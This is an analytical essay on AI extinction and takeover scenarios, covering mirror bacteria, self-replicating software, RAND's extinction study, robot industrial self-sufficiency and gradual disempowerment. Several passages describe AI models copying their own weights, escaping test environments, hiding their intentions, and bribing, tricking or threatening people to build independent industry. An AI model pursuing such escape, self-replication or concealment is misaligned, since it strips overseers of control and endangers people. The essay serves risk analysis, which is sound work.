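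Experts disagree about which case is more realistic. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biochemist Andrew Ellington expected mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones. Participants at an American workshop in September 2025 could not agree on how the immune system would respond to a mirror organism or whether one could survive outdoors, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). One of them, Karl Thompson, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking.

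In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, says it shouldn't be hard to check whether immune systems would miss mirror bacteria. Researchers could test this with individual mirror molecules, without building a living organism. Computer simulations from his centre suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against them. The case for immune evasion is less certain, partly because some of the sugars that help immune systems recognise threats already vary in handedness between species.

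### What scientists and governments have done about mirror life

Researchers had warned of the danger in 1992, also in *Science*, but funding mostly continued. As late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells. The 2024 warning had much more effect. According to *Mirror Life*, a Think Global Health article by two of the scientists who signed the warning, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped, as far as they know. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in stating that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe.

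UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not pay for such work. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can cross them.

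The American government has gone further than most. Its policy of 20 July 2026 prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote counts the creation of mirror organisms as such research (United States Government, 2026). Agencies have 180 days to write the detailed rules. The prohibition does not yet cover privately funded research, which the government says would need further legislation. It also excludes most purely computational work, including the use of software to design new organisms, so an AI could design an organism without falling under the ban until someone tried to make the organism with federal money. The White House will have a group monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

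Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the near-unanimous opposition to it would suggest. One difficulty is that mirror molecules could make good medicines, because they last longer in the body than ordinary ones, and a separate molecule cannot reproduce. Scientists want to continue that work, so someone has to decide when it gets too close to a living cell. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that it may now be possible to detect mirror life, which would help if prevention failed.

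All this is encouraging evidence that people can act on a danger before it arrives. It is less help against a misaligned AI, which would ignore a moratorium. Rules that make the materials hard to buy would still slow it down, for the same reason they would slow down a terrorist.

Mirror life would still have to be invented. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, Glickstein (2026) says that scientists might be able to develop it in the next ten to 30 years. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts, and Adamala and colleagues say that a mirror one would be far more complex than any feat of biological engineering so far. The physics is less uncertain than for diamond-like machines, since a mirror bacterium on its own should work just as its natural twin does, but the amount of laboratory work needed is just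 as uncertain. If an AI could do 20 years of that work ten times faster, it would still need two years, laboratories and somebody to run them.

### Programs that copy themselves

Software copies itself faster than any organism can. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer, a program of fewer than 400 bytes, spread between computers that had a particular flaw, and at first the number infected doubled every 8.5 seconds. It infected about 75,000 machines. At the initial rate that would have taken little more than two minutes, but the worm's own traffic clogged the networks, so it took about ten minutes to reach nearly all of them, after which few vulnerable computers were left to infect.

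Copying a leading AI model involves much more data. If its files total a terabyte, sending them over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, and the receiving computer needs enough specialised chips to run the model, which most computers don't have.

Early evaluations of whether AI can replicate itself tested easy cases. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported on two freely available models, each given control of a computer containing the model's files. One started a working copy of itself in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. This is a modest achievement, since copying files is one of the simplest things a computer does. Escaping from a company's servers and continuing to run elsewhere is much harder.

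RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, divided self-replication into smaller tasks. AI models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model files out past simple security. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

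Those models are now old, and OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, so relying on the weaknesses that RepliBench found in 2025 would be unwise. Still, a model that passes each part of a test might not survive for months while its owners, and perhaps the police, are looking for it.

An AI cannot make new hardware just by copying itself, however good it becomes at spreading. A bacterium makes its offspring out of food, but a program needs a machine that people have already built and that somebody else owns, powers and repairs. The number of suitable machines limits the number of copies. A company that notices strange activity on its chips can turn them off.

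Turning off every machine that runs a self-replicating AI might be difficult. Owners may not know which machines to suspect, and shutting down everything that hospitals and banks depend on would do great harm. An AI that earned money could rent its machines and look like any other customer. If defenders erased all but one in 10,000 copies, about thirteen doublings would restore the original number. So people could fail to get rid of the AI, but it could not outlive them unless something kept the power stations and chip factories running.

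Fast growth also makes hiding harder. Slammer was obvious within minutes because it slowed internet connections. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to spread slowly, as Sable does, and give up most of the advantage of fast growth. A fast-spreading disease is also harder to hide, because more doctors look for the cause as more people fall ill, though a long delay before symptoms would weaken this effect.

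### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction with threats that people already understand. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

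Vermeer and his colleagues examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and they think nuclear weapons would most likely fail to cause human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

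RAND's team judged pandemics a plausible threat, though with a large obstacle. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill about 99.99995%. The team thought that designed pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But some communities could isolate themselves when they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to infect or kill those people some other way.

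Industry can make greenhouse gases that are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave no part of the Earth habitable, whereas people could survive ordinary global warming by moving as far as the poles. An AI would have to organise the production of these gases without international monitors catching it.

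The team concluded that extinction would be immensely challenging to bring about and could not happen by accident, but they could not rule it out, so their hypothesis did not quite hold. They found that to succeed, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and keep its secret, and continue operating after society had collapsed and nobody was left to support it. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

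That list does not include a new technology, so RAND's study is the best support there is for the claim that an extinction story can work without one. The study also shows how much the original story depended on its invention, a single machine that reached every person on Earth at once and left the AI with its own industry.

The last survivors matter so much because an AI that is very likely to reach any one isolated community may still fail to reach them all. Suppose 100 communities isolate themselves, and the AI has a 99% chance of reaching each one, independently of the others. Its chance of reaching all of them is about 37%. With 1,000 communities, it is less than one in 20,000.

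The calculation assumes that the AI gets one try. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the main critique of RAND's study, disputes a similar assumption. It argues that an AI which had already taken control would have no reason to hurry. The AI could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. Governments have committed genocide with very simple technology once they had power over their victims. If people could never regain control, the AI would have billions of years to finish, so it could keep looking for any community it had missed.

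If the AI has permanent control, the Observatory is surely right that it could kill everyone. But gaining that control is the hard part, and the critique assumes it. RAND's team studied an AI that still has to hide from people, win their help and reach the machinery, and the obstacles remain for that AI. The critique is a strong objection to using RAND's study as reassurance about what would happen after a takeover, but it gives no reason to think a takeover is more likely.

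RAND's conclusion also applies only to the three threats the team chose. A superintelligence might find a fourth, but an argument based on that possibility again depends on an unknown invention.

Vermeer thinks the remaining risk does not justify stopping AI development, because people would lose too many benefits. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more carefully for new diseases and investing in AI safety research. The first three would be worth doing even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

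### Is this less speculative than nanotechnology?

Self-replication and pandemics are real, whereas no one can say that of molecular assemblers, so to that extent the story deserves its reputation for being more down to earth. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, says that past natural cataclysms might have wiped people out if they had happened now. It also calls the whole subject deeply uncertain.

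The evidence is weaker for outcomes closer to extinction. Natural pandemics have killed millions of people, but none has come close to killing everyone. An engineered disease that could kill nearly everyone would need a design that nobody is known to have. Mirror bacteria might keep infecting people, animals and crops long after escaping, which would make isolation a much poorer defence, but they do not exist and may not for decades. Computer worms have spread worldwide in minutes, but people removed them and carried on.

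The greenhouse gases RAND considered are the exception. They exist, industry knows how to make them, and enough of them would kill everyone. But they don't copy themselves, so the AI couldn't start with a small amount and let it multiply. It would need an enormous chemical industry to keep producing the gases until there was enough, and the people it meant to kill could see this happening the whole time.

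## Could an AI do without human industry?

Premise 5 is that the AI's new technology would let it do without the people who run its power stations and make its chips. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that without such a technology, an AI that killed everyone, as in *AGI Ruin*, would also destroy itself. Power grids have many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and their supply chain is among the most complicated ever created.

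Perhaps the AI could learn all this work after everyone was dead, but its survival would then depend on skills it had never tried. Practising first would be safer for the AI but much easier for people to detect. AI Impacts points out that it is probably far easier to tell whether an AI is making chips or running its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals.

This argument applies only to an AI that has to survive to get what it wants. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to remove human control (premise 3). One reader objected that the article overlooks obvious workarounds for some of these problems because it never considers them from the perspective of an AI trying to solve them. Most of the disagreement about premise 5 is over how effective those workarounds would be.

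### Why a pandemic is not enough

A reader suggested that Yudkowsky use engineered pandemics as his example, because people find them easier to believe in than nanotechnology. He replied that a pandemic could not replace nanotechnology in his argument, because it would not give the AI its own means of manufacturing. He imagines the AI redesigning algae to build enough computing hardware to run the AI.

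Binder, whose solar power study Epoch AI praised, doubts that anything like algae could do this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, he writes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but cannot generate electricity, hold a large structure together or move energy over long distances. That is true of natural algae, but Yudkowsky means redesigned ones. Yudkowsky's support for premise 5 therefore depends on the same unproven invention as premise 4.

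Other readers suggested that after a pandemic the AI could keep itself running with ordinary robots. Yudkowsky answered that a moderately intelligent AI could not use existing robots to rebuild a collapsed world economy, though he expected that a superintelligence could. One reader thought he was setting the standard too high, since most of the economy exists to feed, house, heal and entertain people, and an AI would need none of that. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how much of the economy the AI would need.

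### Turchin's scenario

Turchin, in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, argues that the essential requirement is a robotic infrastructure that can run without people. Nanotechnology is the best candidate because it supplies several things at once:

| What nanotechnology supplies | The AI's problem without it |
|---|---|
| Secrecy until the attack | People see the robots and attack them before they are ready |
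| An attack that reaches everyone at once | Survivors have time to fight back |
| Independence from people | The AI still needs people to supply its electricity |
| Construction within weeks | The first AI loses its head start |
| Far more computing power than chips | The AI depends on a few data centres, and other AIs catch up |

Turchin then imagines a world in which nanotechnology doesn't work and extreme intelligence is impossible. An AI first gains control of one country by working through people, for example as the secret adviser of an elected leader. It then builds robots that build more robots. He guesses this might take about a year. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

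The year of building is the least convincing part. Turchin says the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. If the country started with a tenth of the world's industry, that would take 3.3 doublings, so each would have to take less than four months. If it started with a hundredth, each would have to take less than eight weeks. He also expects the AI to build underground for secrecy, which would rule out solar power, and he admits hiding so much industry could be difficult. Other AIs might use the delay to take over countries of their own.

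However, the scenario separates killing everyone from ruling the world, which the original story combines. Without any robots, an AI could kill everyone, and itself, or rule the world by making people work for it. It needs an industry of its own only if it wants to get rid of people and carry on afterwards.

### Closure

In engineering, an industrial system's "closure" is the share of its own parts that it can make. A system with 100% closure could keep growing without outside help. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a set of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. These factories can reproduce only as a group, and nobody expects a single robot to copy itself by hand.

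Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she lists some of the work this would involve. The AIs would have to repair their power supply and buildings, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over a longer period, they would also have to replace materials that ran out and cope with any pollution they caused.

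A closure of 99% sounds close to independence, but it is not. Suppose the closure by weight is *c*, and the AI has stored *S* tonnes of the parts it cannot make. Even if nothing wears out, it can build at most

*S*/(1 − *c*)

tonnes of machines. With 1,000 tonnes of stored parts, a closure of 99% allows 100,000 tonnes of machines, and a closure of 99.9% allows a million. That improvement might take years of engineering, yet it adds little more than three doublings.

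In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue that a few jobs that machines cannot do would hardly slow an automated economy. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could leave the other 19 to machines, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He thinks somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. This is a good argument about an economy that still has people in it, but an AI that had killed everyone would have nobody to do the twentieth task, and production would stop.

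### Why chips are the hardest part

Chips are difficult to make, but not because they use up a lot of resources. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder estimates that if robots did the work, the computing industry would take about ten days to produce enough to replace its own equipment. Electricity generation from today's solar panels would take about 19 months.

Chips are difficult to make because of the precision and knowledge involved. Only a few companies, in different parts of the world, can carry out each step. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things that nobody has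 written down, such as which settings stop a machine from failing.

Cotra answered that companies would probably train AIs to do this work while the experts were still there, because automating it would be profitable. She added that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Collier, who chaired the debate, asked about the many obscure suppliers further up the chain, where companies have less reason to train an AI. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those jobs.

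Her first answer seems stronger, but it requires people to bring AI into their factories before it turns on them. Her second depends on how many times an AI could fail and still succeed, the same question that made the invention step hard to judge.

An AI might not need to copy the existing chip industry. Byrnes points out that people designed it to make chips cheaply, not simply. He suggests making them with electron beams, because the equipment is much easier to build than the most advanced machines that chipmakers use now. It is also extremely slow, so the AI might need millions of these machines in warehouses covering square kilometres. That would make little commercial sense, but this might not matter to an AI with no competitors and plenty of time. Byrnes's suggestion is a good reply to the claim that the AI would have to rebuild every step of today's supply chain, though the job would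 still be large.

### How fast could robots multiply?

Suppose an AI starts with 10,000 useful robots and wants 10 billion, more than one for every person alive today. That is a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings.

| Time for each doubling | Time to reach 10 billion |
|---|---|
| One year | 20 years |
| Six months | 10 years |
| Six weeks | 2.3 years |

Forethought estimates that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct the work, the first doublings would take about a year each. One of its methods compares what American factories produce in a year with the value of their equipment. This gives a doubling time of about two years, which better management by AI might cut to a year or less.

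Its other method starts by comparing a robot's price with the value of its work. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. In Binder's more optimistic example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks.

Even if a robot paid for itself in six weeks, the robot population would take longer than that to double, because making more robots also requires factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, which the owner might spread over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the owner would have to recover that cost about ten times faster. Forethought therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time from five months to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would reduce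 the cost of design and management.

Later doublings could be faster. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. It bases an upper limit for the growth rate on animals, including rats, whose populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions. This is weak evidence, since robots, unlike rats, would need computer chips to be made for each new generation.

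Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and it never falls below six weeks. The AI then goes from 10,000 robots to 10 billion in about six and a half years. It spends the first four and a half of those years reaching 640,000. Because growth is slow at first, the AI would spend most of the time with a small number of robots that people could still destroy.

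Binder reaches a similar starting speed by a different method. He uses government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to work out how fast they could all expand if machines did the work and most of the output went into building more machines. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes the time it takes to build things. He assumes no new technology, so the maximum growth rate could be higher.

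That speed applies to an economy that machines already run. Binder thinks total production would take several years to double the first time, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then double again in another two. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it to the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but shows very little about how likely it is.

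In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder asks the narrower question of how quickly a power system could produce enough energy to build another one. Manufacturers make today's solar panels to last for decades, and much of the panels' weight protects them from the weather. Binder's design would last one year and use as little material as possible. He includes storage, power lines, factories and transport delays in his calculation, and finds that the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

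The design is a limit on growth, not a forecast. It assumes abundant robot labour, decades of engineering progress, and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder says that robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains and could limit growth more than energy does. So energy probably would not prevent a very fast expansion, but his calculation doesn't show whether chip factories could keep up.

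### Robots in 2026

The starting figure of 10,000 robots is realistic in terms of production numbers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production was doubling every six months. But most of these robots cannot do much useful work, and customers mainly buy them for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which do a great deal of useful work, was about 570,000 a year and was doubling only every eight years.

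Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision gears, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These figures assume that people run the factories without any help from the new robots.

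Researchers disagree about whether robots mainly lack good bodies or good brains. Lee thinks their hands and balance are still far worse than ours, and he worries even more about repairs. If a motor in the elbow wears out after a week, the robot costs more than it is worth. It also could not multiply, since it would break before doing enough work to replace itself. About six years earlier, Lee wrote that delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. Those robots worked well but are still uncommon.

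Binder thinks robots have lacked a capable brain. People with simple two-pronged hooks for hands have farmed and welded, and workers have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. These examples show that a clever operator can do a lot with a crude hand. They are weaker evidence that robots could do their own repairs, because people maintained the hooks and arms.

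In their debate, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20. Cotra's forecast also allows for a superintelligence that skips ordinary robots and invents small machines based on biology. Yamakawa (2024) suggests that complete independence could take more than a century with current technology, and much less with human help. That estimate relies on a language model's difficulty ratings for each task, so it deserves little weight.

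### Could an AI rebuild from scrap?

These forecasts mostly assume that the AI builds its industry while people are still alive. Byrnes thinks it could do much of the work after everyone is dead, and he defended this view against a sceptic in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*.

The commenter argued that robots and solar panels depend on an enormous network of suppliers and would stop working within weeks or months if civilisation collapsed. An AI that had not already automated the economy might then need at least 300 to 3,000 years to recover. The commenter accepted that an AI could eventually take over, but thought it would find replacing human industry harder than killing people.

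Byrnes replied with a deliberately simple case. Everyone on Earth drops dead, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses, and later from data centres, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. The robots also build others from salvaged parts and repair any that break. Solar panels can work for 30 years, so Byrnes could see nothing that would fail within months. He agreed that making new chips would take a long time, but no one would be left to interrupt the AI.

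The commenter answered that the power grid would fail within days or weeks. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel for this reason. The commenter, who had missed that detail, conceded that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

That was a real concession, but it depends on how much hardware the AI needs. If Byrnes is right that one chip is enough for a human-level AI, 100 million salvaged chips could run 100 million workers. If each worker needed 10,000 chips, the same chips could run only 10,000 workers, which might be too few to restart a chip industry.

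The chips would also wear out. If they lasted six years on average and failed at random, fewer than 4 million of the 100 million would still work after 20 years. If they lasted 30 years on average, about 51 million would. The AI could improve its chances by keeping them cool and clean. Salvaged robots are another weak point, since each generation of improvised machines might be less reliable than the last. An AI that had a choice would therefore do better to wait for a working industry than to rely on salvaged equipment.

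### Human helpers

Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could also quickly get people to do the early work by hiring, bribing, tricking or threatening them. He compares it to Stalin, who became a dictator without superhuman abilities. The commenter replied that Stalin took over institutions that already existed, waited a long time, and left much of the practical organisation to others. They expect any successful AI takeover to look much like that.

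Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. No AI could secretly control that many. If automation reduced the number to a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of traitors or prisoners might be enough to do the work. Cotra and Lee both think it would be useful to know how this number is changing, and Cotra wants someone to map the whole process of making and running AI, counting the people and machines at each step.

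Lee doubts that the number of people needed will fall to thousands soon, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person to do the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. But he thinks people wearing cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes they would refuse.

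### Slower and easier to see

The robot route needs no unknown physics. Robots, solar panels and chip factories already exist, and the human economy shows that a system of such things can reproduce itself, at least with people in it. This makes premise 5 easier to believe than in *AGI Ruin*, where the AI needs a machine that may be impossible to build in time to become independent of human industry.

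In return, the AI gives up most of its speed and secrecy. Even on fairly generous assumptions, it would need years to build enough robots, and it would be weakest at the start. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, which satellites and people living nearby could see. The commenter who argued with Byrnes thinks even one extra year would matter, because companies could do much more to control their own AIs if an escaped copy could achieve little outside.

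But people may not see a robot factory as a threat. Binder expects investors to invest heavily in automated factories, and any country that refused them would soon fall behind one that didn't. A misaligned AI might then have to hide only its intentions while people built and paid for the industry it needed.

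## Could people lose control gradually, without any attack?

People might also hand control to AI that has no hostile intentions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence over the future through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without any attack, even if every AI does roughly what its owner asks. They call this gradual disempowerment. They published a shorter version in July 2025 as a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

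The argument doesn't depend on a secret weapon or a sudden leap in AI ability, but anyone making it has to explain why billions of people would let themselves become powerless and how that could lead to extinction.

### Why societies serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. People keep it that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
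3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. When people lose influence over one system, they find it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

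The second step is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because they earn wages. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make things for people with little to spend.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and machines that replaced the police might not refuse.

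Cultures need people to pass them on, so a belief that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. This limits how harmful beliefs can become. AI could keep such a belief going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in training data. Other companies' models could later adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

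Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that has people check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical board that overrules its AI and then watches the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. Workers also have less reason to spend years training for a job they expect AI to take, which makes it more likely that AI will take it.

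Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to protect people from the economy, or on voters to protect them from governments, can just move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

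### When a state stops needing taxpayers

Suppose a state raises $100 billion a year, of which $90 billion comes from taxes on people's work. It spends $15 billion a year on schools and clinics. If it closed them, people would become less skilled and less healthy, and taxes from their work would eventually fall by a fifth, or $18 billion a year. Even a ruler who cared only about money would keep them open, because closing them would save only $15 billion a year.

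Then AI replaces most workers. Only $10 billion now comes from people's work, and AI companies pay the other $90 billion. Closing the schools and clinics would lose only $2 billion, so the ruler would come out $13 billion ahead.

| | Taxes from work | Total revenue | Loss from closing | Saving from closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $90bn | $100bn | $18bn | $15bn |
| AI replaces most workers | $10bn | $100bn | $2bn | $15bn |
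| AI adds to what workers produce | $90bn | $900bn | $18bn | $15bn |

In the last row, a more hopeful case, work again supplies only 10% of revenue, but people earn as much as before, so closing the schools still loses money. The financial reason to keep people healthy and educated disappears only if their work loses its value, not merely if AI companies become very rich.

The ruler's reason to keep people content does depend on the share of revenue that comes from their work. A general strike would cut off 90% of revenue in the first case and 10% in the other two. If machines also did the work of the army and the police, the ruler would have even less to fear from unrest.

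Governments have reasons to look after people besides needing their work, including elections, laws and ordinary decency. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies give them a lot of attention. But pensioners can vote, and many have children who work and pay taxes, so they are an imperfect test of how governments would treat people whose work was no longer needed.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future with "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. They say citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics, while rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

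The record of these states is mixed. Kuwait gets about 90% of its government revenue from oil, so it resembles the second row of the table. The emir holds most of the power, but citizens get free schooling and health care, and many have government jobs. Equatorial Guinea also grew rich from oil, but most of its people stayed poor. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is. Political scientists disagree about how much oil explains any of this. The comparison somewhat supports the fear that people would lose their political voice, but gives less support to the fear that governments would let them starve.

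The comparison with oil states may also be too reassuring. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, and a state run by AI might not. On the other hand, foreign workers do much of the work in the Gulf states and have far fewer rights than citizens, so good treatment does not always depend on being useful.

### Christiano's slow failure and sudden failure

Some of this argument goes back to Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two ways things could go wrong if developers cannot get AI to try to do what people want.

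In Christiano's slow failure scenario, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, and those measures gradually stop reflecting what people care about. Police forces bring down the number of reported crimes, eventually by hiding their failures and discouraging complaints. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to do some good with the money, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People do get richer for a while, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong. Human values end up as only one fairly weak influence on the future, though Christiano doesn't say that everyone dies.

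The sudden failure starts with AI systems that seek influence. Training may favour them by accident, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. They behave well as long as doing so gains them influence. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures. The influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating, and people cannot get rid of them afterwards.

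Some readers thought this story involved no force. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the phrasing of Christiano's essay encouraged this mistake. He argued that by that stage any effective army would consist of robots, so AI systems in conflict with people would control military force that people could not overcome. The sudden failure is therefore a takeover, much like the robot takeovers in the previous section, though it follows a long period of growing dependence.

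Only Christiano's slow failure is a forerunner of gradual disempowerment, though he assumes that developers fail to give AI the right goals. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each AI faithfully follows its instructions, because the companies and governments giving those instructions would no longer need people.

### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described how a gradual loss of control could end in human extinction. "Multipolar" means that many AIs or companies hold power, not just one.

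In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it manage their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other. He calls this network the production web. Within a few years it can run with no outside help, and its workers retire on generous terms.

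The web sells people a huge variety of cheap goods. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition cases usually depend on whether consumers are worse off. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and even their own boards are unsure whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer do, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

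Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He thinks competition works similarly, so fixing one company or one AI might change very little.

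The comparison also suggests a remedy, since persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be easier than holding back one person. Critch recommends both reducing the pressure to compete and giving individual AIs better goals.

His fastest version again depends on a sudden new technology. In it, automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day. If none of them shut down, one factory would become more than a million in eight days. The slower versions are easier to believe, because companies could spend years building the web in public, with customers paying for it.

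### Would people own the AI and live off it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Forethought researcher Tom Davidson, is one of the most detailed critiques. Davidson accepts that people would no longer earn wages, but argues that unless the law changed, the AI's owners would still be people, who could live on their profits and have AI invest the money for them. If AIs did earn wages, competition from endless copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, leaving the AIs nothing to save. Governments could also tax the AIs heavily.

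Davidson concedes that a few people might own nearly everything. He regards that as a serious danger, but a different one from humanity as a whole losing power.

Kulveit answered in the comments that owning shares might protect people less well than it seems. During a technological revolution, it is hard to own part of everything that will matter. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them, so relying on share ownership makes it even more important that governments continue to care about people.

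Davidson asked why that would be more of a problem than it is now. A defender of the paper replied that someone who loses their savings today can still go to work, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good answer, because people would lose the ability to fall back on wages just when they came to depend on their property.

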